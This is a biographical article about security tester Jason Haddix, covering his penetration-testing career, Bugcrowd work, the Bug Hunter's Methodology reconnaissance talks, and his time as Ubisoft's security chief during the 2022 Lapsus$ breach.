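# Jason Haddix: from bug bounty hunter to founder of Arcanum Information Security

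## From help desk to Bugcrowd: the career before Ubisoft

Jason Haddix is an American security tester, teacher and company founder. He spent his early career breaking into clients' systems at their request. He topped the 2014 ranking of outside researchers at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, then joined its staff, and later ran security for the video game publisher Ubisoft. Since January 2024 he has headed his own firm, Arcanum Information Security, which sells training and testing, including tests of applications built on AI models. Other testers know him mainly for a series of conference talks, The Bug Hunter's Methodology.

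Haddix finds vulnerabilities for a living. These are flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. In a penetration test, a client hires a firm to attack an agreed set of systems for a fixed time and report what it broke into, how it did so, why it matters and how to fix it. The client pays for the time even if the testers find nothing serious. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid flaws they report, so someone who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. Haddix said in a profile on Bugcrowd's site that bounty targets are often heavily fortified and that the best hunters he knows spend weeks or months on a single one.

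The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, usually has to act on all these reports. A CISO buys the tests, decides which flaws to fix first, and is accountable when a real attacker gets in. Haddix became a CISO only after about twelve years on the attacking side.

### Fake IDs and a college course

Almost all the information about Haddix's life before 2007 comes from interviews he gave nearly two decades later. At 19 or 20, he was too young to drink in American bars with his older friends, so he paid a little over $100 for a fake ID. He thought it was dreadful and decided he could make a better one. He told Jack Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, that he learned how on ShadowCrew, a web forum where people traded forged documents and stolen credit card numbers. He bought printers, inks and laminates. Hackers on the forum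 also taught him the web attacks of the time, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page and the site runs them.

Then the US Secret Service shut the forum down and posted a warning for its members on the front page. Police arrested members in several countries. Haddix put his equipment in rubbish bags, drove to another town and burned it in a dumpster.

He has told this story many times, and although the details vary, every version includes a hobby in forgery, a raid and a fright. He told Rhysider that he had sold a handful of IDs, but told Joe South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, a later podcast interview, that he never really sold any. In the Darknet Diaries version, a policeman stopped him for speeding on the way, and he feared the officer would ask him to open the boot, where the bags were. In Delinea's *Going from Hacker to CISO with Jason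 Haddix*, a podcast from his year at the consultancy BuddoBot, the bag was on the back seat, and he wondered aloud why he had not put it in the boot.

A new elective in ethical hacking mattered more for his career. He was studying computer networking at a community college, which offered the class in 2003 or 2004, by his recollection. The material was already out of date. Haddix told the instructor so and ended up demonstrating newer web attacks to the class. The instructor asked whether he knew that people did this for a living, and he did not. He was working nights on a help desk at the time and used the quiet hours to teach himself the rest.

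### Citrix, Redspin and HP

Only Stackforce's *Jason Haddix*, a third-party copy of his CV, dates his jobs to the month. Its first entry is from 2007, about three years after the college course.

| Employer | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Citrix Online | IT generalist | March 2007 to August 2009 |
| Redspin | Senior security engineer, lead penetration tester | August 2009 to September 2010 |
| HP | Senior security consultant | September 2010 to November 2011 |
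| HP Fortify | Director of Penetration Testing | November 2011 to May 2015 |
| Bugcrowd | Director of Technical Operations | May 2015 to September 2016 |
| Bugcrowd | Head of Trust and Security | September 2016 to January 2018 |
| Bugcrowd | Vice President of Trust and Security | January 2018 to October 2018 |
| Bugcrowd | Vice President of Researcher Growth | October 2018 to June 2019 |

Other sources mostly fit these dates but differ somewhat about the start. Haddix told South that in his early IT job he kept pestering the security staff about holes in the company's web applications, which they did not know how to look for, until the company moved him into their group. That employer was presumably Citrix, where the CV records him reporting similar flaws but lists no security post. Nullcon's conference biography, *Jason Haddix*, lists Citrix among the companies where he led security groups,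 a claim no other source supports.

Redspin was a small consultancy that tested banks, among others. Rhysider describes Haddix as a junior tester for two years before HP, but the CV lists thirteen months at Redspin and two senior titles. Time in the security group at Citrix might account for the missing months. Despite the titles, Haddix sounds junior in his own stories. He told South that at his first testing job he was the one who climbed into dumpsters behind banks, and that the team wore a shredding company's shirts so they could walk out with bins of confidential paper. On another job, when he was the most junior person at his firm, his colleagues sent him over the wall of a locked server room through the space above the ceiling tiles. He put a knee in the wrong place, fell through onto his stomach inside the room, and then opened the door for them.

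Haddix stopped running phishing tests, in which testers send staff a fake email to see who will type in a password. After one client's first test, a woman who had fallen for it was no longer at the company, and he did not want to be responsible for that again. He still thinks such tests are necessary, but he leaves them to a colleague.

HP operated on a different scale. It already sold printers and software to very large companies, many of which needed a penetration test to satisfy some compliance rule, and it was easy to add the test to an existing contract. Each job took two weeks, one for the attack and one for the report. Haddix puts his HP total at "probably a couple hundred" tests and his career total at a little under three hundred. The HP figure seems too high if he means tests he did alone from start to finish. At two weeks each, one person could complete about 120 in the four years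 and eight months he spent there, and he was also a director for most of that time. Perhaps the jobs overlapped, or he is counting work he shared. His figures for clients vary too. According to his CV, he tested about a quarter of the Fortune 100 as an HP consultant, and by the time of the Delinea interview he put his career total at maybe 90 percent.

At HP he worked with Daniel Miessler, a security engineer who became his closest friend and later pushed him to start his own company. According to the show notes for The Phillip Wylie Show's *Jason Haddix*, Haddix worked in Shadow Labs, HP's internal penetration testing team. In September 2014 he and Miessler gave a joint conference talk, *Ten Secrets to Secure Mobile Applications* (Miessler and Haddix, 2014). The programme lists Miessler as a principal security architect at HP and Haddix as head of penetration testing at Fortify, HP's application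 security business. Elsewhere his title is Director of Penetration Testing, which he never liked and told HackerOne's *Hacker AFK* was the silliest-sounding thing to have on a business card.

While at HP, Haddix arrived at the oil company Exxon for a two-week test, and the head of security told him that his team could not use their own laptops and would have to wait a couple of days to borrow some. While he waited, Haddix interviewed the client about how its systems fitted together. The loaned laptops blocked every testing tool, and approval for the tools would take months. The security head said, half joking, that the team could use whatever they managed to install. So Haddix started a laptop from a USB stick carrying its own operating system. Because the laptop's protections ran only under Windows, he could then edit the Windows files, give himself an administrator's account and install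 what he needed. He and the security head have been friends ever since.

### Two million cheques

The test Haddix described most fully to Rhysider was of a large international bank, which he and one colleague tested together. They began with reconnaissance, which means finding everything an organisation has exposed to the internet before testing any of it. A big bank may have hundreds of public web servers, and they looked for these by searching for the bank's standard legal text and guessing addresses from a long list of likely names. The colleague then tested the servers while Haddix tested the bank's new mobile app.

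The app let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it. Haddix routed the phone's traffic through an interception proxy, a program that sits between an app and its server and lets the tester read each message. He saw the app convert the photograph to data and send it to the bank's systems, which rebuilt the picture and stored it in space rented from Amazon's cloud service. The app revealed the address of that storage, and when Haddix visited it, he found about two million cheque images, each with a customer's address and account number. Whoever set up the storage had left it without a password, so anyone who knew the address could view the images.

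Haddix called this a decent-sized finding, but not the most critical ever. He also found a username and password that a developer had written into one of the app's settings files. He tried them, without much hope, on the management page of one of the bank's exposed web servers, and they worked. From that page he could upload a program and take control of the server, which held customer names and transactions and was connected to the bank's internal network. This gave the testers a second route to customer data.

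The bank took the report well. It put its entire mobile development team on a call, had Haddix explain what he had found and how to fix it, and agreed that the fixes were important. He did not name the bank, and a non-disclosure agreement covers much of the detail, so the story rests on his word, though it is believable. He said it happened in the early years of Amazon's storage service and of depositing checks by photo, and that developers still leave passwords inside apps.

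### The Bugcrowd ranking

While directing penetration tests at HP, Haddix also hunted bug bounties. Bugcrowd, founded in 2012, runs bounty programmes for other companies. Its founder, Casey Ellis, said in Delinea's *Episode 94* that Bugcrowd did not invent the bug bounty, and that its new idea was a platform connecting outside hackers with the many organisations that could use them. Researchers climb the platform's leaderboard by finding flaws in the programmes it hosts. Each year the company honours whoever is on top during the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences, and Haddix held that place in 2014. The CV dates his time as a Bugcrowd researcher from March to October of that year.

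Haddix probably ranked number one in 2014, though biographies disagree about the date. Dark Reading's *Jason Haddix* and his own slides from the period, *The Bug Hunter's Methodology*, both give that year. The speaker's note to Hacker101's *The Bug Hunter's Methodology v4* says he held the top rank for two years, but the sources closest to the event don't support this. The Phillip Wylie Show gives 2016, which is unlikely because he was a Bugcrowd manager by then.

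His all-time rank has slipped since. He was 29th in 2020, according to Hacker101, and 51st in 2023, according to SANS's *Jason Haddix*, a biography from his year at BuddoBot. By 2025, a conference biography from OWASP, a non-profit for software security, had him at 57th. The rank measures how much someone has found on one company's platform over the years. It excludes anything reported elsewhere and paid penetration tests, which made up most of Haddix's work. It also falls when other researchers overtake him, as one would expect while he worked full-time in management, so the decline isn't evidence that he got worse. A rank of 57th is still very high on a platform with tens of thousands of registered researchers, though many of them may never have filed a report.

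### Running triage

On 18 May 2015, Bugcrowd announced that Haddix would manage the analysts who triaged reports from its crowd of more than 16,700 researchers (Bugcrowd, 2015, *Top Ranked Security Researcher Jason Haddix Named Bugcrowd Director of Technical Operations*). An open invitation to report flaws brings in mistakes, duplicates and trivial findings along with the real ones. Clients were paying Bugcrowd partly to check each report, reject the false ones and rank the rest before passing them on.

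Haddix's biography from those years, InfoconDB's *Jason Haddix*, credits his team with triaging over 15,000 vulnerabilities in a single year and advising more than 300 client programmes. That is about sixty vulnerabilities per working day, or about fifty per programme over the year. His CV gives another figure, also self-reported, of 22,000 for "2018-2019 alone". If that period runs from January 2018 to his departure in June 2019, the pace is almost the same.

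The job also involved keeping relations good between researchers and customers, according to the same biography. Researchers earn little or nothing when analysts reject their reports or rate them as minor. In the 2015 announcement, Haddix complained that the security industry tends to automate researchers out of jobs and cut quality to raise output. He argued that Bugcrowd could not do that because researchers were what it sold. Such claims are common in press releases, but his later roles at the company did move in that direction. As Vice President of Trust and Security, he led a group of engineers and bug hunters that worked on matching researchers to the technologies they knew, giving them better tools and advising clients on fixes. His last title there was Vice President of Researcher Growth. He also began giving The Bug Hunter's Methodology talks in these years.

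The lesson Haddix most often draws from his time as a tester is the importance of communication. He told Delinea that finding a flaw is half the job, and reporting and presenting it is the other half. Clients already know they have vulnerabilities and have far more work than they can manage, so a tester has to explain why a particular flaw matters to their business. He told Bugcrowd that he wished he had learned this earlier, because even the best discoveries achieve little if the people in charge don't understand the impact.

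A freelance job he described to Rhysider shows what he means. The client's pornography site reset passwords to just five digits. Haddix could request a reset for any account and then try all 100,000 possibilities in about fifteen minutes. He did this to the owner's administrator account at three in the morning, so that the owner would not notice. On the closing call, Haddix learned that the owner had known his password rules were weak but had kept them because customers like to log in without trouble. After seeing what an outsider could do with them, the owner tightened the rules and replaced the five-digit reset with an emailed link.

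Haddix left Bugcrowd in June 2019, and the next month Ubisoft put him in charge of its security.

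## The Bug Hunter's Methodology talks, 2015 to 2022

In the Bug Hunter's Methodology talks, Haddix explains the steps and tools he uses to look for vulnerabilities in a company's websites and apps. He gave the first, *How to Shot Web* (2015), on 8 August 2015 at DEF CON 23, a large hacker conference, less than three months after joining Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd repeated it as a webinar. That year he also taught a hands-on version at AppSecUSA, a software security conference, which listed it as *The Bug Hunters Methodology* (2015), the title used for later talks.

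Haddix started with his own way of working, then went through what the top bug hunters had published about web and mobile flaws and collected their techniques and the places they repeatedly attacked. In the closing credits, he thanked more than a dozen people and teams for tools, word lists and research, including Miessler for help with the method, the slides and the data. So most of the individual techniques were other people's, and Haddix's contribution was to choose among them and put them in a usable order. He had collected too much for a 45-minute slot, and he put the material on the code-sharing site GitHub as a free project under his username, jhaddix, noting that he had yet to go through half of the research.

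### Hired testers and bounty hunters

The slides for *How To Shot Web* open by comparing the financial incentives of hired testers and bounty hunters. A hired tester looks mostly for fairly common flaws, has no competitors and has a reason to report as many flaws as possible. The client judges the work by what Haddix calls a "sniff test", presumably whether the report looks thorough. A bounty hunter competes with everyone else on the programme. The company pays according to the harm a flaw could do, not the number of flaws reported, and normally pays only the first person to report each one.

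Haddix concluded that hunters quickly find the easy 80 percent of flaws and should concentrate on the rest. He advised them to look for parts of a company's systems that few people had tested. These included obscure subdomains (addresses such as shop.example.com under a main domain), companies the target had recently bought, redesigned pages, mobile sites and new versions of apps. He also recommended checking for services that an ordinary browser doesn't show, and mentioned an administrator's console at Facebook that had no password.

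The comparison is too generous to crowdsourced testing, which his new employer sold. Good penetration testers look for difficult flaws too. They also check the whole agreed scope, which a bounty can't promise because hunters work where they expect to be paid.

The same slides include a routine for testing a website in about fifteen minutes, which Haddix said could find most of its critical flaws. Among other things, the tester checks whether an old login still works after logging out, and whether changing an account number in a web address brings up someone else's account. These flaws are common, so the routine fits poorly with the advice to look for rare ones. It makes more sense on a site that other hunters haven't found, where the easy flaws are still there.

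### Versions 2 to 4

Haddix gave version 2 in 2017 at LevelUp, Bugcrowd's conference. A Bugcrowd forum thread, *Level 2017 Discussion*, confirms the year, and the slides, *The Bug Hunters Methodology v2*, link to an article dated 13 July 2017. In the slides he introduces himself as Bugcrowd's top hunter of "2014-2015", which may be the source of the later claim that he spent two years at number one.

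Version 2 added several kinds of flaw that the first talk had left out or barely covered. One was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a website's server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, possibly one inside the company's private network. Another was blind cross-site scripting, in which the hunter plants code that runs later on a page the hunter can't see, such as an administrator's screen.

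It also compared tools for guessing subdomains. Haddix gave each a list of 1,136,964 possible names to try against one unnamed target. Massdns found 213 subdomains in 84 seconds, while Gobuster took 21 minutes to find 87 and Blacksheepwall took more than four hours to find 61. Massdns is fast because it splits the list among many of the servers that look up internet names. One target is too few for a reliable ranking, but Massdns was fast enough that a lone hunter could now routinely try a million names on every domain. Haddix later warned, on a slide in capitals, that none of this automation replaced walking through the application and understanding it.

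A revision, *The Bug Hunters Methodology v2.1*, lists his title as Vice President of Trust and Security, so it dates from 2018. It adds tools for sites that rely heavily on JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, and covers filters that protect a company's main site but not its development copies.

Version 3 followed at LevelUp in 2018. Pentester Land's *Conference notes* (2018), which an independent viewer published that June, show the recon portion starting with only an organisation's name. By then Haddix had dropped several tools he used to recommend, including his own script, Enumall, because it was slow and searched too few sources. He announced that the future of the methodology was Bugcrowd University, a free course with new material every quarter, but he left Bugcrowd a year later and continued the talks independently of the company.

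Haddix was at Ubisoft when he presented version 4 in 2020. He gave the talk at NahamCon, a conference for bug hunters, according to Class Central's *The Bug Hunter's Methodology v4.0*, and again that August at DEF CON's Red Team Village. The slides for *The Bug Hunter's Methodology v4.01* divide the method into recon and application analysis, but recon now filled the whole talk. New material included searching GitHub for code that employees had published by mistake, and recognising a company's servers by the small icon browsers show in a tab. Haddix also graded other people's recon software from C to S, the top grade, and warned that the grades rested mostly on gut feeling. The main editions of the series came out in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, although Hacker101 billed it as yearly.

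### From a company's name to its forgotten sites

Suppose a furniture retailer called Alderfinch runs a bounty programme covering everything it owns. Large organisations often register the blocks of internet addresses they use, and anyone can search the registrations. The hunter searches for Alderfinch's name, finds two blocks and scans them. One server has a security certificate, a public file naming the domains it serves, that lists a wholesale site the main website doesn't link to.

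Haddix recommends doing the name search by hand, because an automated search for a word like "tesla" can return networks belonging to someone else. The registrations also miss servers that a company rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, so the hunter needs other ways to find domains. A business database shows that Alderfinch bought a lamp maker, Glowbarn, in 2017. Glowbarn's old website is still up, so the hunter checks that Alderfinch still owns the company and then adds its domain to the list. Searching domain ownership records for Alderfinch's name or email addresses may turn up more domains, though Haddix rates this the least reliable source because many results are unused or irrelevant. Companies also tend to put the same visitor-tracking code and copyright line on all their sites, and the hunter can search for both.

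Each domain may have dozens of subdomains. The hunter collects names from search engines, certificate records and web archives, then guesses others from a list. Haddix does both because collecting misses unrecorded names and guessing misses unusual ones. In this example, the hunter finds dev1.glowbarn.example in the archives, also tries dev2, and gets a response.

By now the list might have 400 addresses, many of them dead or leading to the same page. A tool visits each one and takes a screenshot so the hunter can look through them quickly. According to Pentester Land, Haddix skips anything that redirects to the main site, and usually help desks and email portals too, because those tend to be secure by default. He prefers custom applications other than the main website, because the owner has probably put less effort into them. In this example, dev2 is a trial ordering system that Glowbarn's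 staff set up before the sale, and it still holds customers' addresses. The hunter checks that the bounty programme's rules allow testing there before looking for flaws.

trickster.dev's *Notes on TBHM v4 recon edition*, another independent summary, calls this a breadth-first approach. The steps also feed back into each other. If dev2 sits in a block of addresses that the first search missed, the hunter can scan that block too and perhaps find more domains.

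Alderfinch's security staff need the same list, because they can't repair or switch off a server they have never heard of. They have some advantages over the hunter, such as access to cloud providers' bills and the company's domain accounts. But those records may well omit whatever Glowbarn's staff set up and never handed over, and an outside search can fill some of the gaps. Their job is also harder than the hunter's, because they have to find every forgotten site and the hunter needs only one.

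### The application edition

Haddix covered the other half of the method in a separate talk at NahamCon in 2022 because the material no longer fit in one talk. According to trickster.dev, he said that many people were teaching how to carry out a particular attack, but not how to find flaws systematically. He also gave an application analysis talk at H1-702, a live hacking event in Las Vegas.

Haddix treats an application as a stack of layers. The company's own code runs on top of or alongside the server's open services, the web hosting software, the site's development framework, ready-made libraries and connections to other companies' products. Much of this is standard software with publicly known flaws, so the tester starts by identifying what the site uses and scanning for those flaws.

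Next the tester looks for pages that no visible link leads to. Web archives may list old ones, and a company's mobile app often contains addresses that its website doesn't show. When a directory requires a password, Haddix keeps guessing at addresses below it, since the owner may not have protected everything inside. He said he had found a huge amount of private data this way, as well as access to a control panel for text messages. If the site runs on paid software, he suggested posing as a possible customer to get a demonstration from the vendor, then noting the addresses the software uses. This involves a small deception of the vendor, which may have no part in the bounty programme.

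Six questions then guide the analysis of the application itself:

- How does it pass data between the browser and the server?
- How does it identify users, and does it check that a request really comes from the user it names?
- Does it serve several customers or levels of user, whose data it has to keep apart?
- What would do unusual harm to this particular business?
- What flaws have people found in it before?
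- How does it defend against the common attacks?

The fourth question depends most on knowing the business. On the streaming site Twitch, for example, Haddix would pay special attention to stream keys, the secret codes that let people broadcast on their channels. A tester working from a standard list of flaws might overlook them.

The tester uses the answers to decide where to spend time. Haddix also keeps a "heat map" of features that tend to have flaws, including file uploads, account pages, error pages and connections to outside services. He decided what to check first using HUNT, an earlier research project that matched parameter names in web addresses to the flaws they tend to accompany.

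### Uptake and the problem of duplicates

People were pointing beginners to the methodology by early 2017. A slide deck from ROOTCON (2017), a hacker conference in the Philippines, presents it as the method to follow but also promotes Bugcrowd. In its write-up of a Miessler talk, *Mechanizing the Methodology*, the security newsletter tl;dr sec, a more independent source, recommends Haddix's talks because they show how he thinks, which helps listeners with problems the talks don't cover. By March 2025, 4,016 people had bookmarked the GitHub project and 811 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Bug Hunters Methodology*. These figures indicate wide interest but don't measure whether the methodology helped anyone find more flaws. Haddix kept revising the material after 2022 and discussed the updates on the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast in 2024. Paid courses later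 grew out of the material.

If thousands of hunters follow the same method and run the same tools on the same company, they will find the same forgotten sites and report the same flaws, and usually only the first to report each flaw is paid. *Crafting your bug bounty methodology*, from the bounty platform Intigriti, advises hunters to develop their own approach so that they file fewer duplicates. In *How to Find Better Bugs with JR0ch17*, the hunter JR0ch17 says he gets few duplicates; he usually skips the search for subdomains and spends his time on a company's core applications. Neither source is directed at Haddix. By contrast, Bugcrowd's *The two faces of bug bounty hunting* says manual hunters run a higher risk of duplicates because they work more slowly, though they also go deeper. None of the three sources gives figures.

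In 2022 Haddix himself warned that hunters who point Nuclei, a popular free scanner, at the same targets as everyone else will mostly find duplicates. He advised using it on new or obscure targets and writing new checks as soon as someone publishes a flaw. He also told hunters to watch a company's site, newsletters and conference talks for changes, so they could be the first to test new code. This advice is reasonable for people with the time or software to keep watch, but the casual hunter who copies the slides is worse off than in 2015, when fewer people knew where to look. Duplicates hardly matter to penetration testers or a company's own security staff, who need to know about a flaw however many other people could have found it.

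## Security chief at Ubisoft, the Lapsus$ breach and BuddoBot

Haddix prepared for his interview at Ubisoft, the French publisher of Assassin's Creed and Just Dance, by doing reconnaissance on the company, much as he taught bug hunters to do. He told Delinea that he mapped everything he could see of Ubisoft's systems from outside. He found that a couple of its developers had put passwords on GitHub and reported this to the company, which had not yet set up a bug bounty.

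Then he went to the Montreal office and presented a security plan. Ubisoft kept buying studios, and he guessed that it had lost track of some of what it owned and that attackers were targeting old systems nobody had switched off. He proposed keeping a list of everything the company exposed to the internet, setting up a process for fixing the flaws in it, and deciding which kinds of attack to prepare for first. He also talked about cheating and abusive players. He says he was the only candidate who brought a technical plan and that Ubisoft hired him because of it, although he knew nothing about its existing security programme. After he joined, he decided he had been "50% right".

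Some of the plan would have suited almost any company of Ubisoft's size. In the same interview, Haddix said all the big companies he had tested had much the same problems, starting with systems staff had set up without telling the IT department. But the passwords on GitHub were specific to Ubisoft, and they were a good clue to what later went wrong there.

### Security at a games publisher

Haddix ran security at Ubisoft from July 2019 to January 2023, according to Stackforce. GitGuardian's *Lessons from Lapsus*, an article based on a podcast interview with him, gives 2022 as the year he left, though the two dates may be only a few weeks apart. His CV lists his title as Head of Security and Risk Management, but he and his interviewers generally say CISO, which fits his duties.

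Haddix puts Ubisoft's staff at 22,000. Other figures range from about 19,000, in Silicon Republic's *Ubisoft issues company-wide password reset after being hacked* (2022), to GitGuardian's "more than 25,000". By any of these figures, Ubisoft was far bigger than Bugcrowd. His group handled the usual corporate work, such as privacy rules, building security, staff logins and disaster recovery plans. It also ran the bug bounty, responded to attacks and had its own red team, which simulates real attacks on the whole organisation. Other work was specific to a games company, such as testing games for ways to cheat and fighting piracy.

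Games companies attract an extra kind of attacker. In DomainTools' *Playing Defense* (2024), a write-up of a podcast interview, Haddix said that governments try to break into Ubisoft as they would any successful business, but that young hackers also attack games companies "for the clout" or to change how a game works. Making theft unprofitable does little to deter someone who mainly wants to boast about getting in.

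Haddix made the inventory from his Montreal plan a priority. "You cannot defend what you don't know you have," he told DomainTools. Ubisoft had between 40 and 60 games running, each on its own set of servers and software, and every studio it bought added more. He had discussed the same problem of forgotten websites in his bug-hunting talks, but now he was responsible for finding them before someone else did.

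### The breach of March 2022

On 10 March 2022, Ubisoft announced that a "cyber security incident" the week before had temporarily disrupted some of its games, systems and services. It had reset passwords across the company as a precaution, and outside experts were helping its IT staff investigate. It said everything was working normally again and it had no evidence so far that anyone had seen players' personal information. Users had complained of problems on 4 March, according to *Ubisoft confirms cyber security incident resets staff passwords*, a news report copied to the MalwareTips forum.

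Ubisoft didn't say who was responsible. *Ubisoft says it experienced a 'cyber security incident'* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a report by Jay Peters of The Verge that a group took credit the following evening. The group was Lapsus$, which extorted companies by stealing their data and threatening to publish it. It had already claimed attacks on the chip maker Nvidia and on Samsung. There was little public evidence. According to Gizmodo, the group posted news of the hack on the messaging service Telegram with a smirking emoji, and it wasn't clear how badly the attack had hurt Ubisoft.

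Haddix has since attributed the attack to Lapsus$ in a talk, "Tales from the Breach", which he gave in 2023 at the RSA Conference, a large security event. The summary in Thinkst's *Tales from the Breach* (2023) doesn't name Ubisoft, but it says Lapsus$ breached his organisation in 2022 even though it had plenty of money, security products and staff. Haddix wanted to know how so many well-prepared companies had fallen to such attacks, so he read other victims' public notices and talked privately with their security chiefs. According to GitGuardian, he spoke to more than 40 security chiefs, many of them from companies the gang had also targeted. He was still giving the talk in 2024, when Farnum and Van Ryder interviewed him in *Kids These Days with Jason Haddix* about the version he gave at HOU.SEC.CON., a Houston security conference.

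The pattern he describes needs little technical skill. Malwarebytes' *If only you had to worry about malware, with Jason Haddix* (2024) summarises it from an interview. The attackers got employees' passwords from criminal markets and got around two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone). Then they used the companies' internal websites to steal documents. Haddix and his peers called this "a browser and a dream". He said a large company's manuals, project plans, source code and server controls are all on internal websites, so an intruder with a working login can reach much of this just by clicking around.

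Security software has trouble spotting an intruder who uses an employee's account in a browser, because much of it watches for suspicious programs and the intruder doesn't have to install one. In GitGuardian's *CISO advice*, a video from his time at BuddoBot, Haddix said that attackers like Lapsus$ move around quietly, collecting documents and passwords. Once they have enough accounts, they use many of them at once, too fast for the security staff to respond.

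It's hard to tell how much of this happened at Ubisoft. Malwarebytes attributes the pattern to attacks on Haddix and his colleagues at other companies, and he worked it out partly from their experiences. The pattern fits Ubisoft's password reset, since a company that suspected intruders of using stolen passwords would want to reset all of them. But a cautious company might do the same before it knew how they got in. The theft of internal documents wouldn't contradict Ubisoft's statement either, because its assurance that there was no evidence of access covered only players' personal information.

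The accounts also give different impressions of the damage. Ubisoft called the disruption temporary. GitGuardian wrote that the outcome was milder than at many earlier victims, and credited Ubisoft's internal security, which Haddix had been running. Haddix told Delinea that attackers had taken down the company's network and services, that it "lost a lot of money", and that this was by far the worst thing that had ever happened to it. But he was talking about several attacks, and Lapsus$ wasn't the only group to get in while he was there. eXputer, a gaming site, mentions a ransomware attack in 2020, and SoS-VO's *Ubisoft Reveals 'Security Incident' Forcing Company-Wide Password Refresh* mentions another attack in December 2021. So the worst losses may not have come from Lapsus$. Ubisoft's announcement gave no cost for the March incident, and Haddix gave Delinea no total.

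### Passwords in code and chat

Suppose a developer pastes a database password into a chat message so that a colleague can run a report. Two years later, an intruder gets into one employee's account, searches the chat for "password", and logs in to the database. The login looks normal because the password is valid. The database may hold passwords that the intruder can use to get into other systems.

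Security staff call such passwords, and the keys that programs use to log in to each other, "secrets". Haddix said the Lapsus$ breach taught him how important it is to manage them, and he described a programme at Ubisoft with four parts:

- **Detect:** The company searched its code, chat and documents for secrets that people had already left there. It wrote its own search patterns for kinds of secret that only Ubisoft used. The red team had orders to look for them too, and the company also checked new software automatically as it was built.
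- **Prevent:** When a developer tried to save code containing a password, a check on the developer's computer stopped it and explained where the password should go.
- **Respond:** Ubisoft gave developers a secure store, a product called Vault, which also changed passwords automatically. Haddix said a company can't just block people from doing something the wrong way without giving them a right way.
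- **Educate:** His team taught developers and other employees not to put passwords in chats or documents, and to use password managers. It also built a tool for people who did need to share one.

Each part helps make up for gaps in the others. If a developer in a hurry skips the check on their own computer, for example, the company can still catch the password when it builds the software. Changing passwords frequently means that any password the searches miss may soon be useless. Frequent changes are probably the hardest part to do well because, as GitGuardian warns, cancelling a password that a forgotten program still uses can knock a system offline.

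GitGuardian sells software that searches for secrets, so the advice suits its business. Haddix joked in the video that people would think the company had paid him, and said it hadn't. He said his former colleagues were still using the programme, but gave no figures for how many exposed passwords it had found or prevented. He knew before Ubisoft hired him that its developers sometimes published passwords. If he built all four parts only after the breach, as his account suggests, he did it in his last ten months there.

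### Downtime and leaked data

Haddix told Delinea that he had thought about security the wrong way for most of his career. As a tester, he could explain why a flaw was critical and which of a company's most valuable systems it exposed. After the attacks on Ubisoft, he decided that downtime is the most expensive thing that can happen to a business.

He gave the example of Ubisoft's games. When one goes offline, he said, people can't play it or buy in-game items, and the company loses millions of dollars. He argued that a leak of user data costs much less. It harms the brand, and the company may have to pay for customers' credit monitoring, but he said the stolen passwords are usually scrambled and everyone's email address is already all over the internet. He made an exception for celebrities trying to keep their details private.

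Yet he said that none of the tests he had bought or carried out checked whether the testers could take the company offline. Clients ask testers to get control of the internal network or to reach user data. They have a good reason to leave outages out, since proving the point on a live system would cause the outage they want to avoid. But testers can stop one step short or work on a copy. For instance, they could show that they had reached the controls for a game's servers and could have switched the servers off.

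Haddix gave the interview in September 2023, while an attack was disrupting MGM's casinos in Las Vegas, and he used the attack as an example. He said casinos take in an average of $1.3 billion a day from the gaming floor, and that MGM might lose close to $2 billion. The daily figure can't be right for one company, as it comes to about $475 billion a year. The following month, MGM told investors it expected the attack to reduce its quarterly earnings by about $100 million. His estimate was about twenty times too high, but $100 million is still a large loss for a few days of disruption, so the example supports his general point.

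Better examples support his side. *Crisis-Tested Data Controls* (Burroughs, 2025), a set of slides on a Virginia state government website, describes NotPetya, an attack in which hackers sent harmful updates to more than 12,000 companies through accounting software. The attack spread around the world within hours and left companies unable to use their computers.

The same slides cover Equifax, an American credit bureau, where the harm came from stolen data. Thieves took records on about 147 million people in 2017. Equifax kept selling credit reports and later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting government cases. Addresses and Social Security numbers are much harder to change than a password, and keeping them safe was a large part of Equifax's job.

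Even a list of email addresses can do more harm than Haddix acknowledges. The CISO Signal's *The HubSpot Hack* describes how an intruder tricked an employee of HubSpot, which stores customer lists for other businesses, in March 2022. The intruder got into the accounts of dozens of HubSpot's clients, mostly bitcoin and cryptocurrency companies, and took names, email addresses and contact details, but no cryptocurrency. The addresses may well have been public already, but the breach also revealed that their owners probably held bitcoin, which could help a thief choose whom to trick next.

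Some of the harm from a breach doesn't appear in a company's accounts. According to the ICRC's *Cyber security incident* (2022), hackers got into personal data that the Red Cross held on more than 515,000 people. Many had been separated from their families by war or disaster, and some could be in danger if the wrong person learned where they were.

So Haddix is probably right about a company like Ubisoft, which earns money only while people can play, but he generalises too far. Leaks can hurt even a games publisher. In December 2023, attackers published a huge amount of material from another studio, Insomniac Games, and eXputer warned that the same could happen to Ubisoft, which had a Star Wars game and several Assassin's Creed titles in development. Lapsus$ relied on stealing data and threatening to publish it, and Malwarebytes reports that some ransomware gangs had switched from locking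 victims' computers to doing the same.

A vulnerability is one way into a company's systems, and downtime is one possible result of an attack, so a company can worry about both. The useful part of his argument is the advice to fix flaws in order of how much each would harm the business, including through lost service.

### Open calls, office politics and BuddoBot

After the breach, Haddix invited Ubisoft's whole technical staff to the calls where his team went over what had gone wrong, which many companies share with as few people as possible. He told DomainTools that being honest with everybody made the work much easier, and that people in other departments came to understand what security needed from them. This makes sense for attacks that depend on passwords in chats and documents, because the people who have to change their habits are mostly outside the security team. But it also means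 more people learn about weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet, and an intruder who still has someone's login might be able to listen in.

The calls fit his wider view of the job. He told Delinea that many security teams see themselves as their company's police, there to make rules and punish people who break them. He thinks this approach has failed nearly everywhere outside a few strictly regulated organisations.

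He had wanted to find out whether he could be CISO of a company that large. He told DomainTools that he could, but that he "didn't really like it a ton". He missed testing, and most of his time went on what he called politics: keeping different business units happy, presenting the same plan repeatedly, and explaining his priorities. His directors usually wrote the security strategy and brought it to him to approve. He warns people who want to be CISOs that they will spend little time on strategy, and that the job is much easier at a small or medium-sized company, where the CISO can still know about every system.

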